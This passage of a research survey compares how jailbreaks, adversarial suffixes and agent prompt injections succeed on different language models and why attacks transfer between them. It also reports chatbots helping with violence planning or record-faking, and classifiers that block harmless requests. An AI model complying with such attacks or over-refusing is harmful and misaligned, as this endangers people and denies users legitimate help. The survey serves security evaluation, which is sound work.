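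GPT-5 remains a clear case, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano were almost level in prose, at 1.10% and 0.82%, and differed clearly only in verse. That fits both suggested explanations, that a small model misses the request in a poem or that it refuses whatever confuses it. Neither explains the gpt-oss results, where the smaller model understood the poems well enough to give unsafe replies more than twice as often as the larger one. Both explanations may hold for some models, but small size alone doesn't protect a model.

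### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In their joint exercise of August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic compared their models on reworded and disguised requests. In OpenAI's tests, the four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) did much better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though each failed at least a few times. Grader errors caused most of the small gap between the two companies' reasoning models.

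The remaining difference was on requests phrased in the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more vulnerable to these than to any other attack in the set, and o3 resisted them better. In one published example, both Claude models answered a question about how people had promoted racism in the past, noting that the information was for education, while o3 and o4-mini resisted. The answers listed segregation laws, propaganda and biased textbooks. Much of this is in ordinary school histories of the twentieth century, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the rules. The other example is less debatable. When asked how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors, o4-mini gave detailed advice on faking records, and the other reasoning models did not.

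The order was different a year earlier. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted questions rephrased in the past tense better than o1-preview and GPT-4o. The tests differ, but the results suggest that a company can lose its lead in resisting a particular attack within one generation of models.

OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise, with good reason. It used its own internal tests with few adjustments, and it knew its own models far better than Anthropic's. It had picked the 60 jailbreak questions to cover what its own policies prohibit, so Claude was tested against another company's rules. OpenAI had also been publishing its models' scores on jailbreak tests for some time, which gave it a chance to fix the weaknesses those tests exposed.

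A company's own tests can also put its models at a disadvantage. OpenAI tested whether models keep to a developer's instructions when a user pushes against them, using conversations that its testers had developed to break its own models. Claude did slightly better than o3, as OpenAI had expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weak points in the same way. Some external safeguards were relaxed for the exercise, so it also can't show which finished product was harder to misuse.

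Anthropic's half of the exercise mostly examined how models behave in simulated high-stakes situations, often over long conversations, according to VentureBeat. It therefore can't confirm or contradict the past-tense result.

The advantage of reasoning models was less consistent than the overall ranking suggests. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude did better with reasoning switched off. In the poetry tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking gave unsafe replies to 39% of the converted prompts, against 65% for the ordinary Kimi K2. But Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral Medium, had the highest rate of all 25 models, at 77%. Reasoning probably helps only if the developer has also trained the model to use it to check requests.

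### Products that needed no disguise

Some chatbots gave dangerous help without any jailbreak. In a study published in March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys who seemed to be planning school shootings, assassinations or bombings, and ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. On average, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of replies and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

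The products differed widely. Perplexity helped in 100% of replies and Meta AI in 97%. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten helped more than half the time. The other two, Claude and My AI, refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged violence in 76% of replies, often with details of a crisis helpline. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

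ChatGPT's place among the eight is surprising because OpenAI's models were among the safest in the poetry study, conducted at about the same time. The requests probably explain the difference. The poetry study's prompts came from a benchmark in which each prompt is meant to be harmful by itself. In the chatbot test, some of the help, such as maps of a school campus, would have been harmless in another conversation. The danger came from clues the researchers had placed around the questions, including racist remarks and terms from misogynist forums. A model may be good at detecting harmful requests in verse but still fail to connect a question about a map with what the user said two messages earlier.

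The test is also rough. Gizmodo called its findings eye-opening but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The 18 scenarios are enough to distinguish Claude from Perplexity, but too few to distinguish products with similar results. Because the researchers used ordinary accounts, their results include the effects of any filters and standing instructions each company had in place.

Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and Google and OpenAI pointed out that they had introduced new models since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and that it applies its rules for under-18s more consistently. The chatbot test exposed weaknesses in both areas. OpenAI compared the new model only with its own earlier one, so the results don't show whether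 ChatGPT has caught up with Claude.

### The models of late 2026

All the models in the poetry study and the joint exercise now have successors. No public test seems to have tried the same reworded requests on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, the latest Grok and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so nobody can confidently rank them. The newest broad comparison is probably the April 2026 benchmark of literary and scholarly styles, where the best and worst models were still more than 70 points apart.

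OpenAI has published the most detail on its recent models, and most of it shows improvement. The clearest example is on cybersecurity jailbreaks, where GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says it focused on system-level protection for GPT-5.6, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and then put more work into the model's own refusals for Astra. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October, resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget OpenAI allowed, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. On requests involving severe biological or chemical threats, Sol's safety score rose from 0.954 to 0.980.

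Progress has not been steady. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* notes that scores on OpenAI's version of StrongREJECT fell from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant. In November 2026, OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had also slipped in GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and it changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card by Mowshowitz (2026).

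SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of several versions of the model with different safeguards. Some of the test requests were about evading biosecurity screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported this on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and the model went on sale on November 17. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

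This is one of the few public cases in which the effects of the model and the filters can be seen separately. Someone who tested only the early model would have concluded that OpenAI no longer cared about biological risks, while tests of the finished product alone would have shown nothing unusual. The case covers one narrow task, and SecureBio's summary does not report how the updated version handled reworded requests.

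Anthropic's recent reports emphasise filters more. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says the model's classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin while it works on their accuracy. The classifiers trigger on harmless requests less often than Claude Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Claude Opus 5's.

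None of this supports ranking OpenAI against Anthropic. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate comes from jailbreaks on one subject, while Anthropic's 99.53% for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from plain harmful requests on many subjects. Even one company's figures cover different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fixed jailbreak prompts and multi-turn attacks separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

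Claims of "no critical jailbreak" are even harder to compare, because other companies do not use the same definition. Anthropic has complained that the industry has no common standard for how severe a jailbreak is, and it has proposed a five-step scale for cybersecurity, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale uses four measures, including how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do and how broad the gain is. If competitors adopted the scale, their claims would at least share a definition.

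The poetry results for the Chinese developers are probably out of date. The attacks in the 2026 MLCommons test did not make DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K2.6 less safe overall, which suggests that not every jailbreak works on these developers' models. The test did not cover verse, so the models may still be vulnerable to it.

### What explains the differences?

Release date explains little of the difference between developers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both came out in September 2025, but their rates for verse were 72% and 10%. DeepSeek's oldest model in the study, R1, did better than its two newer ones. The declines OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-6.2 also show that a new release can do worse than the previous one without the company intending it. Dates matter more when a comparison spans several years, since every company has dealt with some of the attacks that worked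 in 2023.

Filters explain some of the differences between products. For example, Anthropic releases one model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, with different safeguards, so tests of the two products could produce very different results.

Filters are a less convincing explanation for the poetry results. Turning on Google's optional filters might have lowered its 66% rate, but gpt-oss-120b had a rate of only 9% even though people run it without OpenAI's product filters. So most of OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek must have come from how it trained its models.

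Policy is harder to separate from skill. Companies disagree about what a model should answer, so a judge who applies one set of rules to all of them will mark some deliberate choices as failures. The past-tense question about racism may be an example. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 Instant refuses fewer requests for mature content than its predecessor, so a test that counts such content as unsafe would record more failures. That can't explain the whole decline in its score, because OpenAI also reported losses on requests about illicit activity.

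A company also chooses how much its safety filters inconvenience customers. Anthropic says it can widen or narrow the safety margin of its classifiers. When the margin is wide, only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the classifiers are more likely to block disguised requests but also block many innocent ones. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

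The remaining explanation, training effort, is probably the largest cause, though outsiders can only infer it. No company publishes how many reworded requests it trains on or how much it spends, but the indirect evidence is fairly good. OpenAI credits its gains on cybersecurity to new training techniques, and it fixed GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals within weeks of hearing about them. Models from the same company are also similar, which fits this explanation because they usually share training methods and data. Developers that find their models weak against requests written in verse can apparently reduce the weakness, but most had not done so in 2025.

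A low attack success rate may come partly from refusing too much. The poetry study didn't include harmless poems, so it can't show how much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead came from over-refusal. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, gave harmless replies to nearly all single harmful requests while keeping one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That is encouraging, but the harmless requests in such tests are usually in plain prose, and a model that handles those well may still refuse harmless poems.

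## How often does an attack found on one model work on another?

An attack copied unchanged from one model to another works about half the time on some weaker models and less than one time in fifty on several strong ones. Published transfer rates are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "transfer" for three different results.

### What researchers mean by transfer

In the strict sense, an attack transfers when exactly the same input succeeds on both the model it was found on (the source) and another model (the target). *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompt p as transferring from source model f to target model g when a judge c labels both responses, f(p) and g(p), "harmful".

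Other studies show that one technique works on many models, though each model may get different wordings. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion call their 2024 past-tense attack transferable because it worked on several independently trained models, but they generated a new rewording for each attempt. The attack's success on both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that the two models had the same weakness, but not how many of the reworded questions that worked on GPT-4o would also have worked on Claude.

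An attacker can also use the target model's replies to develop a new attack for it. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), known human-written jailbreaks got seriously harmful answers to all 50 test requests from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but to only 8% of them from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. An automated search that developed new attacks against gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 40% of the requests within ten attempts and 90% within a hundred. The search also used a different technique, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a persistent attacker could clearly get harmful answers to far more than 8% of the requests from this model.

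Some papers also use "transfer" when an attack developed for one harmful request works for another on the same model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) measures this separately from transfer between models. Some of the machine-optimised strings in the study failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

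### The decline of machine-optimised strings

Much of the interest in transfer between chat models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023). Zou and colleagues developed attack strings on small open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then tested transfer in the strict sense by trying the strings unchanged on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

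| Target model | Direct request | Best short string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of three short strings or one longer one worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight replies each time, so its rates are not comparable with the others. Later papers tend to repeat the best-of-four figures. Cai and colleagues, for example, cite transfer rates of over 45% for GPT-4 and Claude 1, although no single string reached 39% on either.

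Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) soon contradicted the claim that such strings work universally. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they developed strings in the same way, tried them on 13 open models and measured how many percentage points each string added to the success rate of the direct request. A few models were vulnerable, but the average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Strings developed on the smaller Llama 2 model did not work reliably on the larger one, or the other way round, even though Meta had developed both.

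Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but found little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusions from either result, because OpenAI might have fixed the weakness without announcing it, and outsiders don't know which filters a commercial model has. Their main results concern different target models from those in the 2023 table, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but the difference between them shows how much transfer depends on the target.

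By 2024, the strings were failing on OpenAI's newer models. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison, the success rate fell from 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1% on GPT-4o, even though those strings were made separately for each request, which should have given them an advantage over the all-purpose strings of 2023.

Newer ways of producing the strings have not clearly reversed the decline. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to be an unusually easy target, so success on it is very weak evidence that an attack works on current products. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), however, strings succeeded about as often on GPT-4 (17%) as on GPT-3.5 (15.5%). Some of the successes on GPT-4 may not be due to transfer, since it answered 8% of the direct requests in the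 2023 study.

The clearest recent measurement involves prompt injection (hidden instructions) rather than jailbreaks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested models working as agents with access to tools such as email and banking. Software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion of a text. The researchers took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. Some strings were made for one task and some for many.

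| Target model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings kept roughly a third to three quarters of their effect within the Qwen family and almost none on three of the four commercial models. Transfer between the two Llama 2 models failed, however, so a shared developer makes transfer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

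Hofer and colleagues also used an automated attacker that wrote injections in ordinary language and adapted them to GPT-5. About 5% of these attempts succeeded. When the attacker had four separate tries at developing an injection meant to work on many tasks, at least one attempt succeeded for 30% of the tasks. So GPT-5 was still vulnerable, but an attacker with only a small open model to practise on would probably have missed this.

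### Ordinary language travels further, but unevenly

Ordinary-language attacks can work on models that weren't used to develop them. Bisconti and colleagues wrote their 20 poems without reference to any particular model, and success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the 25 models tested. Because there was no source model, these results show how widely a fixed input works rather than transfer in the strict sense.

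Only one of the 25 models, gpt-oss-20b at 65%, was within five points of the 62% average. Fifteen models gave unsafe replies to at least 70% of the poems, and eight to 45% or fewer. Success also varied by poem, with the most successful working on 21 models and the least successful on six.

An average across models also depends on which models the researchers included. The best short strings succeeded 31% of the time on average across the five commercial models of 2023, but only 1.8% of the time on Claude 2. Adding three more models as easy to attack as GPT-3.5 would raise the average to 37%, with no change in the attacks or the original models. A user or regulator who cares about one product needs the rate for that product.

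The poems and past-tense questions worked on more of the commercial models of their time than the strings did. But the human-written jailbreaks whose success rate fell from 100% on Qwen3-8B to 8% on gpt-oss-120b were also in ordinary language, so readable wording alone does not make an attack transfer. The poems and past-tense questions were also newer than the strings when researchers tested them, and developers had had less time to respond. No public study seems to have taken a large set of ordinary rewordings that worked on one current commercial model and tried them unchanged on the others. The closest evidence comes from competitions, which mostly tested agents.

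### What happened when researchers replayed thousands of attacks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in spring 2025, with prizes for making AI agents break their rules. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models.

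Attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were often vulnerable to the same attacks. Most attacks were tailored to one model and one task, but a sizeable minority needed only small changes to work elsewhere. One of these, with only the task changed, made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

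A later competition gives more precise figures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the agent's final message from revealing it. The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others. These are the results for some of them:

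| Target model | Replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Attacks transferred better from resistant models to weaker ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though 25% to 64% worked on weaker models. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry between two small chat models. Strings from the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than the reverse.

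A model's overall rate in a replay test therefore depends on where the attacks came from. Most of the 2,679 attacks came from weaker models, which favours stronger models. If the researchers had replayed only the 44 from Opus 4.5, every other model's rate would have been at least 44%.

The rates also include attacks replayed on the model where they were found. This makes little difference for most models, but it inflates the rate for Opus 4.5. Its 2.5% amounts to about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 itself. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be at most about 1.7%.

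### Failed transfer or bad luck?

Many attacks do not work reliably even on their source model. If an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, someone who finds it on the first and tries it once on the second has a 50% chance of seeing it fail. It will then seem not to transfer, although the models are equally vulnerable. Researchers should therefore compare the attack's success rate on the target with its success rate when repeated on the source, as Hofer and colleagues and Dziemian and colleagues did.

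Chat jailbreaks also give inconsistent results when repeated. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a study of 20 models, nearly one in five prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score over ten replies. Tests with one reply per prompt, such as the poetry study, can still give a fair estimate of how often attacks succeed on a model overall, but they don't reliably show whether a particular poem works on it.

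### Which attacks get counted

A replay test starts with attacks that have already worked somewhere, so its success rates are much higher than those of ordinary attempts. In the 2026 competition, 8.5% of all attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 45% of replayed attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 0.5% and 2.5%. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adjust it for another. Dziemian and colleagues say this may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

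The same selection makes the low rates for strings more convincing. Hofer and colleagues tried only tasks and strings that had already succeeded on the source model, and these still almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

What researchers choose to release can bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models they tested. They gave the full data to government institutes in Britain and the United States, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones. This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but anyone who studied only the 95 public attacks would conclude that attacks never transfer to commercial models.

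Published success rates can also overstate how well an attack works on the source model. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 published attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models, using a judge that requires a complete answer to the original request. Newer models generally resisted better, and some attacks did much worse than originally reported. Many of the attacks with the largest drops reword the request or break it up, which can change its meaning. The model then answers the changed request, but the answer is of no use for the original purpose. Some apparent failures to transfer may therefore be attacks that never worked well on the source model either.

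Once an attack is public, developers can train their models to refuse it or build filters that block it. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested models in May 2026 and repeated part of the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol after its researchers had disclosed their new attack. Four older attacks had a 0% success rate on 50 requests, a sample small enough that the true rate, though low, could be as high as about 6%. On a second set of requests, the older attacks either had no effect or were blocked before they reached the model. The new attack still worked to some extent, but much less well than on the models tested in May. The study can't separate the effect of the disclosure from other improvements in GPT-5.6 Sol.

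A low success rate for well-known attacks therefore doesn't show that a model will resist new ones. GPT-4o resisted the Vicuna strings almost completely, yet it gave harmful answers to all 50 requests in a past-tense test that allowed 100 attempts at each.

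## Why do attacks transfer?

An attack that works unchanged on two models must exploit something they have in common. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of transfer.

| What the models share | Where transfer should be common | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in safety training | Between models whose developers left out the same kinds of wording | An attack that still works after a developer has trained the model to refuse it |
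| Representations | Between models that organise text in similar ways | Similar models that are vulnerable to different attacks |
| Ancestry | Between versions of one model, or between a model and another trained on its outputs | Frequent transfer between unrelated models |
| Refusal mechanism | Between models that turn signs of harm into a refusal in the same way | Attacks that work by disrupting different parts of the process |

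These explanations overlap. Two versions of one model usually have similar representations, safety training and refusal mechanisms, so transfer between them is consistent with every explanation in the table. More useful evidence comes from comparing models that share only some of these features, such as models with no common ancestor, or models with the same ancestor but different safety training.

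### Two million replies from 20 models

Angell and colleagues ran the largest test of whether similar representations explain transfer. They used 20 open models from 2024, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 inputs. Each model gave ten replies to each input, about two million in all, and a language model scored them by the StrongREJECT criteria.

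The researchers measured the similarity of the models separately, using 10,000 harmless instructions. A model gives similar representations to instructions that it treats as alike. For each instruction, the researchers found the 100 others with the closest representations, its nearest neighbours, and measured how much two models' lists of neighbours overlapped. With three neighbours instead of 100, for example, an instruction about baking bread might have neighbours A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in the other. Two of the four instructions that appear in either list are in both, so the overlap would be 0.5. The actual measure pools the neighbours of all 10,000 instructions, and it was rarely above 0.5.

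Comparing neighbours works even for models of different sizes, whose representations contain different numbers of values. The researchers chose harmless instructions so that refusals would not affect the result.

They then tested how well an attack's strength on the source model predicted whether it would succeed on the target. They measured strength as the attack's average score over ten replies, and counted an attack as successful if at least one of the target's ten replies scored 0.5 or higher. They reported the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

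For example, suppose two attacks that worked on the target had strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 on the source, and two that failed had strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. The successful attack was stronger in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The study's 380 pairs of models are 190 distinct pairs, each counted in both directions. Strong attacks transferred reliably between similar models, and no highly similar pair had a low AUROC. Some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC, so transfer does not seem to require similar representations. Transfer rose in all three pairs that the researchers made more alike on harmless text, which is evidence that similarity, or something that changes with it, is a cause of transfer.

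The relationship was closer to a straight line among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues conclude that it gets stronger as models grow. But only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, four of them within one family, which is too few to establish a trend with size.

### What the correlation leaves open

AUROC measures whether the same attacks do relatively well on both models, not how often an attacker would succeed. It can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only the 100 strongest of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, the AUROC would be 1, even though 99% of the inputs failed.

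Attacks that fail everywhere can also raise the AUROC. Some of the 33 strategies disguise the request so heavily that a small model can't decode it. These attacks are weak on the source and fail on the target, so they count as correct predictions for almost any pair of models. This may partly explain why some dissimilar pairs scored so well.

To measure similarity, the researchers took representations from 80% of the way through each model's layers, because that point predicted transfer best. This is a reasonable way to find a good measure, but it probably makes the correlation look a little stronger than it would if they had chosen the layer in advance.

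In a February 2026 talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for the real cause. A listener objected that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model afterwards would represent text almost identically but respond very differently to harmful requests. Angell replied that using harmless text made the test harder to pass, so finding a correlation there was a stronger result, but he accepted that one could construct counterexamples.

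Similarity also can't explain why transfer is often lopsided. Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, and the study averaged the two directions of transfer. But in the 2026 prompt-injection competition, attacks transferred better from resistant models to weaker ones than the other way round. Gaps in training explain this more easily. If the resistant model has a few gaps and the weaker model has the same ones plus many others, most attacks on the resistant model will work on the weaker one, but few will transfer the other way.

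The published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that attacks using a persona transferred far more often than ciphers. It attributes this to natural language exploiting what models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A simpler possibility is that some of the models, which differed enormously in size, couldn't decode the ciphers, so those attacks couldn't transfer to them. In the talk, Angell described a model that only half understood a disguised request and gave a useless reply. The two explanations are hard to tell apart without separate results for models that can decode the ciphers.

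### Is the flaw deeper than a gap in safety training?

Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks reveal a flaw in how models represent text, and that this flaw is more fundamental than safety training's failure to cover unfamiliar inputs. By contrast, Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the past-tense attack worked mainly because past-tense requests were unlike the examples in the refusal training, a case of mismatched generalization.

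The best evidence for a gap in safety training is that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a few hundred examples was enough to stop the past-tense attack. If safety training couldn't fix the flaw, the attack would have kept working. The model also refused more harmless questions afterward. This might mean that its representations didn't separate harmful questions from harmless ones clearly enough, but the mix of training examples was at least partly responsible.

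Making models more alike on harmless text raised transfer. A gap in the refusal examples does not by itself explain this, so representations, or something closely connected with them, must matter too.

The two accounts are compatible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also appeal to representations to explain why refusals carry over to other languages but not to other tenses. If they are right, a model's representations determine how widely it generalizes from each refusal example, and its training data determines which requests the examples cover. Two models with similar representations and similar refusal examples would then fail to refuse the same rephrasings. This combined account also answers the listener's objection, because Llama before refusal training has the same representations as Llama afterwards but none of the refusal examples.

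The claim of a deeper flaw is therefore only partly established. The study by Angell and colleagues gives good evidence that representations affect which attacks transfer. It doesn't show that better safety training would fail to remove the weaknesses, because the researchers never trained a model to refuse the 33 strategies and tested it again. (That would be a useful experiment, especially if it included some strategies that the training left out.)

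### Similar behaviour with different internals

Two models may also share a weakness because they respond to text in the same way, even if they work differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks that change its representations directly, and argues that only input attacks should transfer easily.

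Suppose two simple models each represent a request with two numbers, one for danger and one for length, and refuse it when the danger is above 5. The first model stores danger first and length second, and the other stores them the other way round. Both refuse the same requests, so a rewording that gets past one also gets past the other. But if someone edits the stored numbers directly, subtracting 3 from the first number lowers the danger in the first model and only changes the length in the second.

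Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a model represents an input x as a list of numbers φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x), where w contains a weight for each number. A second model has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix that mixes the numbers together. Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects their outputs equally. However, adding the same δ to both representations changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which are usually different.

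If Q is a random rotation and the representation contains H numbers, an attack designed to have the largest possible effect on the first model has, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times that effect on the second. For H = 4,096, the size used in Llama 3 8B, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to push the output away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The researchers acknowledge that real models don't differ by a random rotation, so the figure illustrates the argument and doesn't predict a transfer rate.

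Their experiments broadly agree with the theory. Attacks made of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words almost never worked on independently developed models, but they often transferred between 13 versions of one small Llama model that the researchers had trained further on different data. The attacks varied a lot in strength from one run to the next, even on the source model, which limits what the failures to transfer can show.

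This is consistent with the finding that independently developed models can be similar enough for attacks to transfer, because the two findings use different measures of similarity. Gupta and colleagues compared the numbers in the representations position by position, and found similarities above 0.9 between versions of one model but below 0.05 between independent models. The two simple models above would also look different by this measure, but their neighbours would overlap completely, because swapping the two numbers doesn't change which requests are close together. When the researchers used a measure that ignores such rearrangements, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99.

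So separately trained models may organise text in much the same way while storing the result differently. For an attack written in words to transfer, the models need only organise text similarly, or perhaps only behave similarly. This is a reason to be careful with the word "cause" in the study of 20 models. Models that respond to text similarly will probably also represent the same texts as close together, and it's difficult to change how a model responds without changing which texts it represents as close, or the reverse.

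### Does common ancestry explain it?

Shared ancestry clearly helps some attacks transfer. Gupta and colleagues also developed machine-optimised strings on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tested the strings on 14 other models. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that the strings worked better on models built on the same language model. The 13 Llama versions provide clearer evidence, although the attacks on them did not use words.

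Shared ancestry is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, though. In 2023, machine-optimised strings developed on Vicuna worked on commercial models from several developers, but strings developed on one size of Llama 2 did not reliably work on another size.

Two models can also be partly related, because developers sometimes train models on text that other models produced, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1. A model trained this way might reproduce some of the other model's behavior, including weaknesses in its refusals. Published information about leading models is too general to show which were trained on another's output, so it is hard to test on them whether attacks transfer more easily between related models.

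There is also some evidence that pretraining may shape refusals. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck et al., 2026) trained tiny models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, then to refuse one of the two tasks. The refusals used the same components that had been most important for the tasks before refusal training. When one component handled both tasks, learning to refuse one made the model refuse much of the other as well, at least early in training.

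If large models learn to refuse in the same way, two models with similar pretraining might develop similar weaknesses even when their developers write the safety training separately. This is a guess, because the study included no jailbreaks and did not test transfer. It also found that the mix of tasks early in training could change how a model organised them, so different models may learn the same skills differently.

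### How models represent harm and refusal

Researchers can make a model refuse more or less often by adding or removing its refusal direction, the average difference between how it represents harmful and harmless requests. If different models use the same direction to refuse, an attack that weakens it in one may well weaken it in another.

The broadest evidence that models share it comes from *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, September 2026), which compared ordinary transformers such as Llama with models that process text in a fundamentally different way. Bosco and Srinivasan looked for a rotation that would line up one model's representations with another's. A rotation turns a set of points without changing its shape, so this works only if the two sets already have much the same arrangement.

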